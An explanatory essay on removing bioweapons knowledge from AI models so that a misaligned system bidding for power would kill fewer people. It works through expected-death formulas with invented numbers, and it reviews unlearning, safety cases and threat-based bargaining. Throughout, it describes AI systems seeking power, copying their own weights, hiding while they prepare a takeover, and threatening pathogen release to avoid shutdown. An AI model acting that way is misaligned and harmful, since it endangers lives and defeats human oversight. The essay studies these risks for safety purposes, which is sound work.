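# Removing mass-casualty weapons knowledge from AI systems to limit the harm a misaligned system could do

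## What knowledge removal is and the two things it might change

Some researchers propose that AI developers delete knowledge of biological and chemical weapons from their models, or never teach it to them. One argument is that even if an AI system turned against its developers and sought power by other methods, it could kill fewer people without this knowledge and would have less to threaten them with.

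The argument separates two questions that discussions of AI risk often merge: how likely AI systems are to take power from humans, and how many people die if they try.

### Misaligned systems and bids for power

A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developer did not intend and would reject. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes two ways this can happen without anyone planning it. First, a developer may reward a stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but the answers did not improve. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent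 ignored it and went to the old place.

An AI system seeks power when it acts to gain resources, access or influence beyond what people have granted it. Money, computers and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any aim, so many researchers expect some misaligned systems to seek them. Bengio and colleagues report a small laboratory example in which a model, when it had the chance, copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights.

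In a takeover, misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power over human affairs, against human wishes. A failed attempt is a bid for power that people stop, whatever harm the system does first. The distinction is not always clear. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can make humans lose control of events, even if no AI system gains control. A failed attempt that set off a severe pandemic might have that result, leaving governments unable to govern even after the system is gone.

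Experts disagree about how serious this risk is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The same review lists three conditions for a severe loss of control: the system must have sufficient capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Knowledge removal affects only the first condition. It doesn't improve a system's aims or reduce its access to computers or money. Its supporters can therefore offer it as a fallback in case other safety work fails.

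### Knowing and declining to tell

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network affect one another. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting text. A fact about a virus is spread across many weights that also serve other subjects, so a developer can't search for it and delete it like a document in a library.

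The usual safeguard, refusal training, leaves that knowledge in place. Developers take a model that has already learned from its main body of text and train it further to refuse dangerous requests. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), summarising earlier studies, describes the common techniques as changing the weights only slightly, enough to hide dangerous knowledge. The knowledge can come back through a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), and sometimes by accident. Safety training is also cheap to undo when the weights are public. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Lermen and colleagues, who did so with a large Llama 2 model for under 200 dollars of computing.

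Refusal has a further weakness against a misaligned system, because it governs only what a model tells users. A system planning an attack for its own ends can use whatever knowledge is in its weights without answering a user's request. Safety training may also make a model less inclined to use such knowledge itself, but the argument about misaligned systems assumes that training for good conduct has failed.

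Knowledge removal covers any method that leaves a model without certain knowledge. There are two main kinds:

- **Unlearning** changes a trained model so that it no longer holds the knowledge. One common technique trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping it good at everything else. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), most research on unlearning has concerned privacy and the removal of data, and its use for AI safety came later.
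- **Data filtering** leaves certain documents or passages out of the training data, so that the model never learns what they contain. The University of Oxford, describing work that filtered biology-related text in this way, gives the aim as denying the model the knowledge entirely, since suppression after the fact is often easy to reverse.

Both have drawbacks. Someone has to decide which of an enormous number of documents are dangerous. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov (2025) points out that this labelling is expensive, and that because larger models learn more from each example, a few missed documents could be enough to restore a dangerous ability. Shilov's method steers unwanted knowledge into a reserved part of the weights during training, and the developer can later delete that part. Much of the knowledge is also useful. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* notes that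 a model may combine pieces of harmless information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces could do real damage to legitimate work.

### Probability and severity

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Here, probability is the chance that misaligned systems take over, and severity is the number of people who die in a given takeover or failed attempt. Similarly, good brakes make a car crash less likely, while seat belts reduce deaths in a crash without affecting whether it happens.

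Other industries already assess likelihood and severity separately. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) reproduce an aviation grid that sets five levels of likelihood against five levels of severity, and they recommend that regulators tolerate only very low probabilities for the worst outcomes. They suggest that a severity scale for AI might run from 10 to 100 deaths at one end to the total disempowerment of humanity at the other. Their definition of a catastrophe is flexible and could begin at thousands of deaths, so a failed attempt that killed that many people could also count as one.

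Nobody knows in advance how many people a particular attempt would kill, so its severity can be described in two ways. Expected severity is the average number of deaths across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The damage ceiling is the largest number of deaths a system could cause with the means it has.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 100 people die in each of 99 failed attempts, and that in the hundredth the system releases a pathogen that kills a million. The damage ceiling is a million deaths and the expected severity is about 10,100, nearly all of it due to the single worst case. If the system had no knowledge of pathogens and instead used a method that killed 1,000 in that last attempt, the ceiling would drop to 1,000 and the expected severity to 109.

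One measure can change without the other. If the system also had some other means of killing a million people, but would use it only once in ten thousand attempts, removing the pathogen would still cut expected severity to a little over 200 but leave the ceiling unchanged. A developer who reports that knowledge removal has made a model "less dangerous" could mean that either measure fell, and evidence that one fell is not necessarily evidence that the other did.

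### From human misuse to misaligned systems

Removing this knowledge was first proposed as a defence against human misuse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommended that developers find ways to remove biological data from training sets, or biological capabilities from finished systems meant for general use. The concern was that terrorists would repurpose such systems. *The WMDP Benchmark*, released by the Center for AI Safety in March 2024, introduced a set of test questions on hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method. Its stated target was again malicious users, in this case those who jailbreak a model.

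The Center also proposed a way to protect legitimate research. The public would get the model without the hazardous knowledge, and approved users such as virologists would get the full version. This helps against misuse, where the danger comes from the person asking, but it helps less against misalignment. The full version would still be running, and if it is misaligned, vetting its users does not reduce the maximum damage it could do.

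In the same month, Clymer and colleagues applied knowledge removal to autonomous systems in their work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it. They sort these arguments into four kinds, using the analogy of protecting a diamond from a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for its safety (deference). They list unlearning among the control arguments, in appendix section A.2.6.

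Some harmful strategies require specific facts, and the entry's examples include building a biological weapon. In the procedure it describes, developers would erase those facts by filtering the training data or by unlearning. They would then repeatedly fine-tune the system (give it a little further training) on related questions and answers to check whether it had picked the facts up again. If it had, they would reset its memory or erase the knowledge once more.

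Clymer and colleagues rate the maximum strength of this argument as weak to moderate, although the summary box beside the text lists it as "moderate". On their scale, a weak argument offers only supplementary evidence, and a moderate one can bring risk down to an acceptable level if others of similar strength support it. They rate it this low because many ways of escaping control need no special facts. For example, a system might persuade its developers or other people to help it, and removing the skill of persuasion might be impossible without damaging the model's general reasoning.

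This is the problem of route substitution, in which a system blocked from one method turns to another. It is a serious problem for a safety case, which has to show that a catastrophe is unlikely by any route. The severity argument already assumes that other routes remain open, so it has to show only that they are less deadly.

### Roger's argument and its limit

Fabien Roger's post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (October 2024) is the fullest early statement of the case for knowledge removal as a protection against misaligned systems. It accompanied a paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024), which found that existing methods mostly hide information rather than remove it. Roger's argument is about what developers could gain from methods that did remove it.

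Roger sorts the knowledge worth removing by how hard it would be for a system to rediscover. The first group, which would be very hard to rediscover, contains biology, "in particular virology", and most facts about the system's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it and how that company stands in world politics. The second group contains knowledge a system could probably work out again with enough thinking time: ideas about how a misaligned AI could become more powerful, known classes of software vulnerability, known persuasion strategies and known jailbreaks. He still thinks this second group is worth removing, provided that developers do at least basic monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He makes exceptions for systems whose job is to defend against those problems.

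Roger does not explain why virology belongs in the first group, but the contrast with the second suggests a reason. A capable system might work out a persuasion strategy by reflection, but the behavior of a particular virus is hard to deduce, and people learned it through decades of laboratory observation. A system that can search the scientific literature could still easily look it up.

Roger claims that removing the listed knowledge would make several kinds of attack harder. "Threatening humans with bioweapons is hard when you don't know anything about biology," he writes. Breaking out of a data centre is hard if 90% of the vulnerabilities a system has learned are fake and trying a fake one would probably expose it. Teaching models false facts is one of the removal methods he considers, though he is somewhat uneasy about users receiving the false information. Planning a takeover is hard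 for a system that has never read a description of one and doesn't know what countermeasures people have prepared.

To protect against a misaligned system, removal must leave the model unable to reconstruct the knowledge when it has a motive to do so, not just unable to answer questions about it. In the discussion under the post, one reader imagined a scalpel that cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, and suspected that a little retraining would restore it. The reply asked whether a misaligned model might notice the gap and use its shape to work out what had been there.

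Roger names two things that removal cannot prevent. A model can still apply permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose. For example, one that helps students with security exercises can also help criminals. A model can also recover removed knowledge, either by reasoning or from text that someone gives it. He expects this second problem to grow as systems become more powerful, and he concedes that removal will not reduce the risk of takeover from radically superintelligent systems, those far beyond human ability. Removal would be useful in an earlier period, when systems are already very dangerous and very useful but cannot yet replace the knowledge they have lost.

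Clymer and colleagues disagree with Roger on this point. They rate the scalability of unlearning as strong, meaning that the argument would still apply to systems whose work humans can no longer reliably check, because some strategies need specific facts however capable the system is. Their example is a cyberattack that depends on details of a server's operating system. Such details are arbitrary, so even a very intelligent system could not deduce them, and the rating is reasonable for facts that a developer can keep secret. But biology is largely published and can be studied by experiment, so Roger's concession seems the safer guide for mass-casualty knowledge.

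Roger also claims more than the severity argument requires. He says that removal would make it harder for misaligned systems to take over, which is true only if some attempts would succeed with the knowledge and fail without it. The severity argument requires only that some failed attempts would kill fewer people without the knowledge. For example, a system that would fail either way might kill a million people with a pathogen before anyone stops it, but only a thousand without one. Removal would then save 999,000 lives without changing the probability of takeover.

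This argument still depends on two conditions. First, the system must be unable to regain the knowledge for as long as the attempt lasts. Roger's argument also requires this. Second, the method the system uses instead must kill fewer people than the one it lost. The first condition is hardest to meet after a successful takeover, because a system that held all power would also control the libraries and laboratories.

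## Probability of takeover and number of deaths: a model of the argument

### Catastrophe without takeover

An AI system doesn't have to take over the world to kill a great many people. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) makes this point with two thresholds. The higher one, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough technological and other superiority for an AI to dominate the world completely. Sotala added a lower one, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He calls a risk catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

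A system could pass the lower threshold with a single skill. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a blog summary of the chapter, Sotala focuses on three "crucial capabilities" that could do major damage (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) and says others no doubt exist. The skill a system would need in biological warfare depends on how well the world can defend itself. It wouldn't need superhuman intelligence, since a human authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a world war.

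Sotala argues that competition could lead an AI system to attack before it is likely to win. Suppose that two systems could each reach a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In one of his scenarios, many systems attack at low odds because they expect worse odds later, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Other systems might seek only enough independence to hold off stronger AIs, rather than control of the world.

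Sotala therefore takes seriously the possibility that an AI acts too early and fails to take over, but still kills hundreds of millions of people. He also thinks such a disaster could weaken institutions and long-term planning, and so contribute to a worse failure by a later AI project. If he is right, making failed attempts less deadly might also make a later takeover less likely.

### Making a loss less likely and making it smaller

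Economists call these two kinds of precaution self-protection and self-insurance, terms Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced in 1972. Self-protection makes a loss less likely, while self-insurance makes it smaller and, despite its name, doesn't require an insurance company. Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt (2010), in *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods*, give the example of a homeowner who installs an alarm to make burglary less likely, or buys a safe to reduce what a burglar can take.

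Training an AI system to have better aims would be self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, while the severity argument treats knowledge removal as self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller. Lohse and colleagues note that some measures are hard to classify. Removal is one of them, because if biological weapons are a system's best chance of taking over, removing its knowledge of them makes takeover less likely as well as less deadly.

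The distinction matters most to people who give the worst outcomes more weight than an average does. Lohse and colleagues prove that as a society becomes more averse to risk, the efficient amount of self-insurance rises. They find no such rule for self-protection, and the efficient amount may rise or fall. This is because the homeowner has paid for the alarm whether or not it works, so if the burglar comes anyway, she loses both her valuables and the price of the alarm, while the safe would help her in that case.

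A cautious society therefore has a reason to want knowledge removal beyond the average number of lives it saves, if removal makes the worst outcomes less severe. The proof applies only loosely here, because it assumes that people suffer losses independently, as with burglaries, whereas a pandemic would strike everyone at once.

### The formula

The severity argument comes down to one sum:

**Expected deaths = probability of an attempt × the sum over routes of [share of attempts by that route × (chance of success × deaths on success + chance of failure × deaths on failure)]**

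A route is the main method a system uses to try to take power, such as a pathogen or a cyberattack, and success means takeover. The routes' shares add up to one, as do the chances of success and failure for each route. Everything after the first multiplication sign is the expected severity of an attempt.

Terrorism analysts work with similar quantities. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005) recommended that the US Department of Homeland Security consistently define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 articles and reports and found that the field mostly treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. In the formula above, the probability of an attempt and the shares correspond to threat, the chance of success to vulnerability, and the deaths to consequence. The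 formula also includes a separate death toll for failed attempts, because a pathogen can keep spreading after people shut down the system that released it.

*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) cautions that an expected value may be a poor measure of events that are improbable but extreme, so the chance of takeover appears below alongside expected deaths. The formula also leaves out anything an AI system might gain by threatening to use a weapon.

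The shares are the least stable numbers in the formula, because the attacker chooses them. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, model a group that divides fixed resources among several targets. The group does best when the last unit of effort adds equally to its chance of success at every target. If one target builds a wall, effort there becomes less productive, so the group moves some of it to the other targets, which makes the walled target safer but puts the others in more danger.

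Lakdawalla and Zanjani write about targets rather than methods, but route substitution follows the same logic. An analyst who removes biology from the sum must also adjust the other terms, because the attempts that would have used biology shift to other routes.

### A worked example

All the numbers that follow are invented. They show how the formula behaves and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose that the probability of an attempt is 10%, and that there are two kinds of route:

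| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Deaths on success | Deaths on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.4 | 0.3 | 3 billion | 500 million |
| Other | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 billion | 1 million |

In this example, biological attempts are more likely to succeed, but most attempts use other methods because systems' circumstances differ. A system with access to a laboratory might do best with a pathogen, while one without might do better with a cyberattack.

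An attempt by the biological route kills 0.3 × 3 billion + 0.7 × 500 million people on average, or 1.25 billion. An attempt by another route kills about 201 million. Weighted by their shares of attempts (40% and 60%), the average is about 620 million deaths per attempt. An attempt has a 10% probability, so expected deaths are about 62 million. The probability of takeover is 10% × (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 2.4%.

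Now suppose that developers remove the biological knowledge completely, and that every system that would have used it turns to another route, with that route's odds and death tolls (full substitution). The chance of takeover falls from 2.4% to 2.0%, and expected deaths fall from about 62 million to 20 million.

Removal makes takeover one-sixth less likely and cuts expected deaths by two-thirds. Most of the reduction in deaths comes from the severity argument alone and would remain even if removal had no effect on the chance of takeover. If the biological route succeeded only 20% of the time, like the other routes, the chance of takeover would be 2.0% with or without the knowledge, and removal would still cut expected deaths from about 52 million to 20 million.

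The same saving can be calculated more simply as the probability of an attempt, times the biological share of attempts, times the difference in average deaths between a biological attempt and one by the replacement route: 0.1 × 0.4 × (1.25 billion − 201 million), or about 42 million. If the replacement route killed an average of 1 billion people per attempt, the saving would drop to 10 million, and if it killed more than 1.25 billion, removal would increase expected deaths.

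The next-deadliest route therefore matters as much as biology does. *Nature plays with dice*, a study of how to divide a limited defence budget among sites, finds that the best policy against chance events is to concentrate money where it has the most effect, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. A misaligned system is an adversary, so a developer who removes virology but leaves open an almost equally deadly chemical route has followed the wrong policy.

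Assuming full substitution may overstate the number of attempts. Lakdawalla and Zanjani acknowledge that protecting some targets can leave attackers with fewer resources overall, so attacks on other targets might not increase. They think this effect is probably small for global terrorist groups, some of which may see no alternative to terrorism. A misaligned system might have many alternatives to attempting a takeover, including doing its assigned work. If every system that would have used biological weapons gave up instead, the chance of takeover would fall to 1.2% and expected deaths to about 12 million.

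They also discuss protection that attackers can't see, such as Lojack, a hidden tracking device for stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so they can't switch to unprotected ones, and Lojack appears to discourage car theft in general. Knowledge removal might work similarly if a system didn't know what it had lost, which is one attraction of Roger's idea of teaching models false facts. If a system tried a biological attack using false information and failed without hurting anyone, the attempt would add no deaths and no takeover. But a careful system would test its knowledge before relying on it.

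### If every takeover kills everyone

In the example, a takeover by a non-biological route kills one billion people, and the survivors live under AI rule. Many people who worry about takeover would reject this assumption, because a system with complete control and no concern for humans might eventually kill them all, however it gained power.

If every successful takeover eventually kills all 8 billion people and the other numbers stay the same, expected deaths before removal are about 206 million, with 192 million from takeovers and 14 million from failed attempts. After removal with full substitution, they are about 160 million, nearly all from takeovers.

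The drop of 46 million is slightly larger than before, but it is only 22% of the total and has a different source. About 32 million comes from the lower chance of takeover, and the other 14 million comes from lower severity in failed attempts. The damage ceiling stays at 8 billion because removal no longer limits the damage a system can do after it has taken over.

On this assumption, the severity argument applies only to failed attempts. Its strength depends on how often attempts fail and how many people failed attempts kill. In the example, failures are more than three times as common as takeovers, but each failure kills far fewer people. The case for removal then depends mainly on Roger's stronger claim that removal makes takeover harder, and a critic can object that a blocked system would simply wait.

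### The backfire case

Suppose that a system without biological knowledge waits, gathers resources and trust, and eventually tries something that succeeds 35% of the time, instead of immediately trying a route with a 20% chance of success. If all attempts follow this pattern, the chance of takeover rises to 3.5%. With 8 billion deaths per takeover, removing the knowledge would then raise expected deaths from 206 million to about 280 million.

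One objection is that removing a plan can't raise the chance of takeover by a system that wants only to take over and judges its chances correctly. Such a system picks whichever available plan is most likely to succeed, including plans to wait. If it would have picked the removed plan, its chance of success falls or stays the same, and if it would have picked another, nothing changes. For example, a system with a 35% chance of succeeding by waiting would wait even if it knew how to carry out a biological attack that offered a 30% chance.

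This limits the system's chance of success but not the number of deaths, because the system isn't choosing plans by their death tolls. Suppose that its second-best plan succeeds 25% of the time, killing 3 billion people if it works and 2 billion if it fails. Switching to that plan lowers the system's chance of success from 30% to 25% but raises the average death toll per attempt from 1.25 billion to 2.25 billion. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* separately examines the case where attacker and defender have radically different objectives, because its results change there. The results would apply directly here only if the attacker's gain were the defender's loss, and a misaligned system may have no interest in human deaths either way.

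For waiting to raise the chance of takeover, as in the backfire case, something in the objection must be false. There are several possibilities:

- **The system is impatient.** It may value power soon over power later, or have a task with a deadline. It would then accept a 30% chance today over a 35% chance in two years, and removal would push it towards the plan that is worse for its own aims and more likely to succeed.
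- **The system makes mistakes.** It may have overrated its biological plan, or feared that its developer was about to replace it when the developer had no such intention. Losing the plan would save it from its own error.
- **Other people respond to the removal.** The objection holds everything outside the system fixed. If developers give a model more access because they think removal has made it safe, the system may have plans that it didn't have before.
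- **There are rival systems.** A limit on one system's chance of taking over doesn't limit the chance that some system does.

The last possibility follows from Sotala's account of competition. Suppose, for illustration, that a system that waits has a 35% chance of taking over if no rival does so first, and that there is a 25% chance that a rival does. Waiting then gives the system a chance of 0.75 × 35%, or about 26%. With biology, it strikes early, because that gives it a 30% chance. Without biology, it waits, because an early attack by other means would give it only a 20% chance. Removing biology therefore lowers the system's own chance of takeover, as the objection implies, but raises the chance that one of the two takes over from 47.5% to about 51%. The 47.5% figure assumes that the rival keeps its 25% chance if the early strike fails.

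The rise is this small only if a failed first attempt would have taught people nothing. If it had frightened governments into shutting the rival down, early failure would have been much safer than waiting, and the rise would be larger. This is a difficulty for supporters of removal. Some of the failed attempts that removal prevents might have served as warnings, although on the numbers used here each would also have killed 500 million people.

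The backfire figure of 280 million also depends on three assumptions unrelated to the system's reasons for waiting. The first is that removal makes every system wait, including the 60% that would never have used biology. It isn't clear why those systems would wait, since the route they would have used instead is still open. If only the other 40% wait, the chance of takeover is 2.6% and expected deaths are about 208 million, almost the same as the 206 million before removal.

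Second, the model assumes that nobody catches a system while it waits. In practice, the time a system spends preparing also gives people time to notice it. To bring deaths back to their level before the knowledge was removed, people would have to catch about 26% of systems before they act, if all systems wait. If only the would-be biological attackers wait, catching 2% of them is enough.

The third assumption is the death toll of a takeover. If a non-biological takeover kills one billion people, as in the first example, expected deaths with universal waiting are about 35 million. That is far below the original 62 million, even though takeover is much more likely. Expected deaths would exceed the original figure only if the waiting route succeeded more than about 62% of the time. If a takeover kills 8 billion people, that threshold falls to about 26%.

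| Case (all numbers invented) | Chance of takeover | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-biological takeover kills 1 billion* | | |
| Before removal | 2.4% | 62 million |
| Full substitution | 2.0% | 20 million |
| All systems wait | 3.5% | 35 million |
| *Every takeover kills 8 billion* | | |
| Before removal | 2.4% | 206 million |
| Full substitution | 2.0% | 160 million |
| Only would-be biological attackers wait | 2.6% | 208 million |
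| All systems wait | 3.5% | 280 million |

In the third row, the two safety aims of preventing deaths and keeping humans in control conflict. Someone who counts deaths would favour removal, while someone who thinks permanent loss of human control is the main disaster, even if most people survive, would oppose it. The formula can't settle this disagreement because it counts only deaths.

Removing the knowledge could backfire, but a large backfire would require a lot to go wrong at once. The weakest part of the backfire argument is the idea that systems with no use for biology would change their plans because they had lost their knowledge of it. The possibility involving developers deserves more attention because it doesn't require any unusual behaviour by the AI.

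### When a smaller loss makes people careless

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) studies how countries divide their spending between self-protection and self-insurance. In its example, an island that floods can build dikes, which make floods rarer, or store food for flood years. Without dikes it floods every other year, and with dikes 15 feet tall it floods every eleventh year. The dikes also make the food stores easier to build up. To have a given amount of food ready for a flood, the island must put all of it aside in a single dry year if it has no dikes, but only a tenth of it in each of ten dry years if it has them.

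If one ministry builds the dikes and another fills the stores, neither may count the saving from protection, and the country then builds too little of it. Ihori and McGuire conclude that, without proper coordination, self-insurance (the stores) will completely displace self-protection (the dikes), and that governments tend to give too little attention to reducing the chance of war and other catastrophes.

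Their general worry applies to AI developers, though the exact mechanism doesn't, because better monitoring doesn't make knowledge removal cheaper. A company that has removed biological knowledge from a model might spend less on checking the model's aims, or deploy the model where the company would otherwise have hesitated to. Either choice would raise the probability of an attempt in the formula.

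The amount of carelessness that would cancel the benefit again depends on what happens after a takeover. In the first example, with full substitution, the probability of an attempt would have to rise from 10% to about 31% before expected deaths returned to 62 million. If every takeover kills everyone, a rise to 12.9% is enough. Supporters of removal who expect a takeover to kill everyone therefore have a strong reason to insist that developers add removal to their other safeguards without relaxing any of them.

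### Partial removal

The model of the argument so far covers only the cases in which an AI system has the knowledge or has lost it completely. Existing methods don't remove it completely. Bengio and colleagues say that unlearning can make models substantially safer, but that researchers have found it hard to build open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) that keep resisting harmful fine-tuning. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that a model may also rebuild a lost ability from the harmless knowledge it keeps.

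The simplest way to include this is to suppose that removal holds in some fraction of the attempts that would have used biology and has no effect in the rest. The benefit and any backfire then scale with that fraction. In the first example, complete removal saves 42 million expected lives, so removal that holds half the time saves 21 million and leaves expected deaths at about 41 million. Removal that holds nine times in ten leaves them at about 24 million. If every takeover kills everyone, removal that holds half the time lowers expected deaths only from 206 million to 183 million.

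Under this model, imperfect removal still has some benefit, so a developer needn't wait for a perfect method. There are two reasons to expect the benefit to be less than proportional.

Removal might make a biological attack harder without making it impossible. Suppose it lowers the attack's chance of success from 30% to 22% without changing the death tolls. A system that cares only about winning will still use biology where it would have before, because 22% is better than the 20% chance it has with other methods. The chance of takeover falls to about 2.1%, most of the way to the figure for complete removal. But expected deaths fall only to 54 million, because the failed attempts are still biological and still kill 500 million people each. The large drop in expected deaths comes when the chance of success with biology falls below 20% and systems switch to other methods. A developer who measured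 only the fall in a model's chance of success with biology could miss this.

The other reason is that removal will probably fail most often in the most dangerous systems, because those best able to rebuild lost knowledge are also likely to be the most capable of carrying out an attack. Suppose half the biological attempts come from weaker systems, which succeed 10% of the time with biology and 5% without it, and half from stronger ones, which succeed 50% of the time with it and 35% without. The averages are the same as in the first example. If removal holds only for the weaker half, expected deaths fall to about 48 million, compared with the 41 million that simple proportion would give. A test showing that half of all models lack the knowledge therefore overstates the benefit, unless it also shows that the most capable models are among them.

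## Threats and bargaining: how a mass-casualty weapon gives leverage

The route model in the previous section counts the people an AI system kills. It leaves out what the system could gain by threatening to use a weapon, even if it never does.

A mass-casualty weapon could give a misaligned AI system leverage, the ability to obtain concessions by threatening harm. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gives an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies explosives to anarchists walks freely past the London police because he always carries explosives, and the police believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. A misaligned system with a mass-casualty weapon might protect itself from being switched off in the same way.

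Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from starting something, from compellence, which makes someone act. Deterrence is usually easier because the side making the threat can wait, the other side knows what it must not do, and each day without punishment is more evidence that restraint will be rewarded. Compellence needs a deadline, a clear end point, and often punishment that continues until the target gives in. An AI system whose sole goal was to keep running would need only to deter people if it made its threat before they began to shut it down. After that, it would have to compel them to stop.

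### Shulman's account

The researcher Carl Shulman described how an AI system might use a biological weapon as leverage in a June 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. His scenario begins with AI systems that have secretly taken control of the servers they run on. They are highly intelligent but have almost no hardware, and people can still destroy the servers. Shulman expects such systems to favour methods that need a lot of knowledge and little equipment.

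Cyberattacks and pandemic pathogens both fit that description. Shulman says biological weapons depend less on large physical facilities, such as uranium mines and centrifuges, than any other weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union's bioweapons programme employed about 50,000 people but, in his view, developed little with the technology of its day. He expects AI systems that surpass the best human biologists to develop far more.

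A system that could kill most people would bargain like a nuclear superpower. A government that discovered the system had taken over the servers would have to decide whether to destroy them, knowing the system could kill most of the country's citizens in return. Patel objected that a government should accept even losses on that scale rather than lose all power to an AI, since the threat was obviously meant to achieve a takeover. Shulman replied that officials would be choosing between certain death now and a chance to catch up later. The system might also promise to treat people well, and officials would have no easy way to tell whether the promise was sincere.

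He doesn't think the threat would be enough for a takeover by itself, but it would hold off many countermeasures while the system built robots and factories that could survive without people.

Shulman is describing AI systems that act early, perhaps because they risk being discovered or replaced by a newer model. If they can stay hidden while people build a largely automated military, they don't need a pathogen, because the military will stop obeying human orders. Removing weapons knowledge would do little to prevent that kind of takeover.

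### What a threat needs

A threat requires the means to carry it out and a target who believes those means exist. For Conrad's chemist, the belief matters more than the explosives. Gregory Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, finds that the secrecy surrounding biological weapons weakens deterrence. To gain leverage from its weapon, a misaligned system would have to reveal something about it, which would warn people to prepare.

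The target must also believe the system is willing to attack. A system that depends on people to run power stations and make computer chips would harm itself by killing most of them. Shulman thinks this may restrain AI systems less than it restrains governments. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so its goals may not include the survival of any particular copy. Those goals might still be met if a few copies survived with enough equipment to rebuild industry. But he calls rebuilding this way a very extreme technological demand, and until a system can do it, carrying out a threat to kill nearly everyone would also harm the system.

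A threat can work even if carrying it out would harm the one who makes it. Schelling points out that pedestrians stop lorries by stepping in front of them, although the pedestrian would suffer far more in a collision. People may also have little to threaten a misaligned system with in return. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect on an uncontrolled system that can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy.

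Finally, the target needs a credible promise that the system won't attack if the target complies. Schelling wrote that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice", and people who expect an attack whatever they do have no reason to give in. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) estimates that powerful states succeed at coercion only a third of the time, and argues that targets often resist because they fear punishment even if they comply.

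Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested part of the explanation in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021). They asked 1,028 Americans to respond to an imaginary dispute with China, in which they varied China's power and its record of restraint. Greater power made China's threats more believable but its promises less so, because a stronger country can more easily come back with further demands. A record of restraint made the promises more believable. The respondents were members of the public rather than officials, and their opponent was a familiar country. Still, the result suggests a serious difficulty for a misaligned system, which would be very powerful and have no such record. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to bind themselves in ways that humans can't, but he is writing about AIs that bargain with each other, and people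 would need some way to check that a commitment was real.

Removing weapons knowledge from an AI system takes away its means of carrying out a mass-casualty threat. It also weakens the target's belief that the system has those means, if the target knows about the removal and trusts that it worked. Removal doesn't change the system's willingness to do harm. It might even make the system's promises slightly more believable, if Cebul and colleagues are right that power makes promises less credible, because a weaker system would be less able to return with new demands.

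### A worked example

Ignoring promises for the moment, people have reason to concede if:

**Probability that the system attacks if they refuse × loss from the attack > cost of conceding**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system threatens to release a pathogen that would kill 1 billion people unless it is left running. Leaving it running raises the chance of a takeover by two percentage points, and a takeover would also kill 1 billion. Conceding therefore adds 20 million expected deaths, so people concede if they think an attack is more than 2% likely if they refuse.

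The probability of attack is the chance that the system has the weapon multiplied by the chance that it would use it if refused. If people put the chance of use at 25%, the outcome depends on how sure they are that the weapon exists:

| Chance people give that the system has the weapon | Chance of attack if they refuse | Expected deaths from refusing | Do they concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no removal) | 10% | 100 million | Yes |
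| 20% | 5% | 50 million | Yes |
| 10% | 2.5% | 25 million | Yes |
| 4% | 1% | 10 million | No |

Removal lowers the figure in the first column, and in this example people refuse the demand only once that figure is below 8%. If they think there is a 10% chance that the system has regained the knowledge, it keeps all of its leverage over this demand. Roger remarks that it is hard to threaten people with bioweapons without knowing any biology. This is true if the system has to prove its threat, but a frightened government might not ask for proof.

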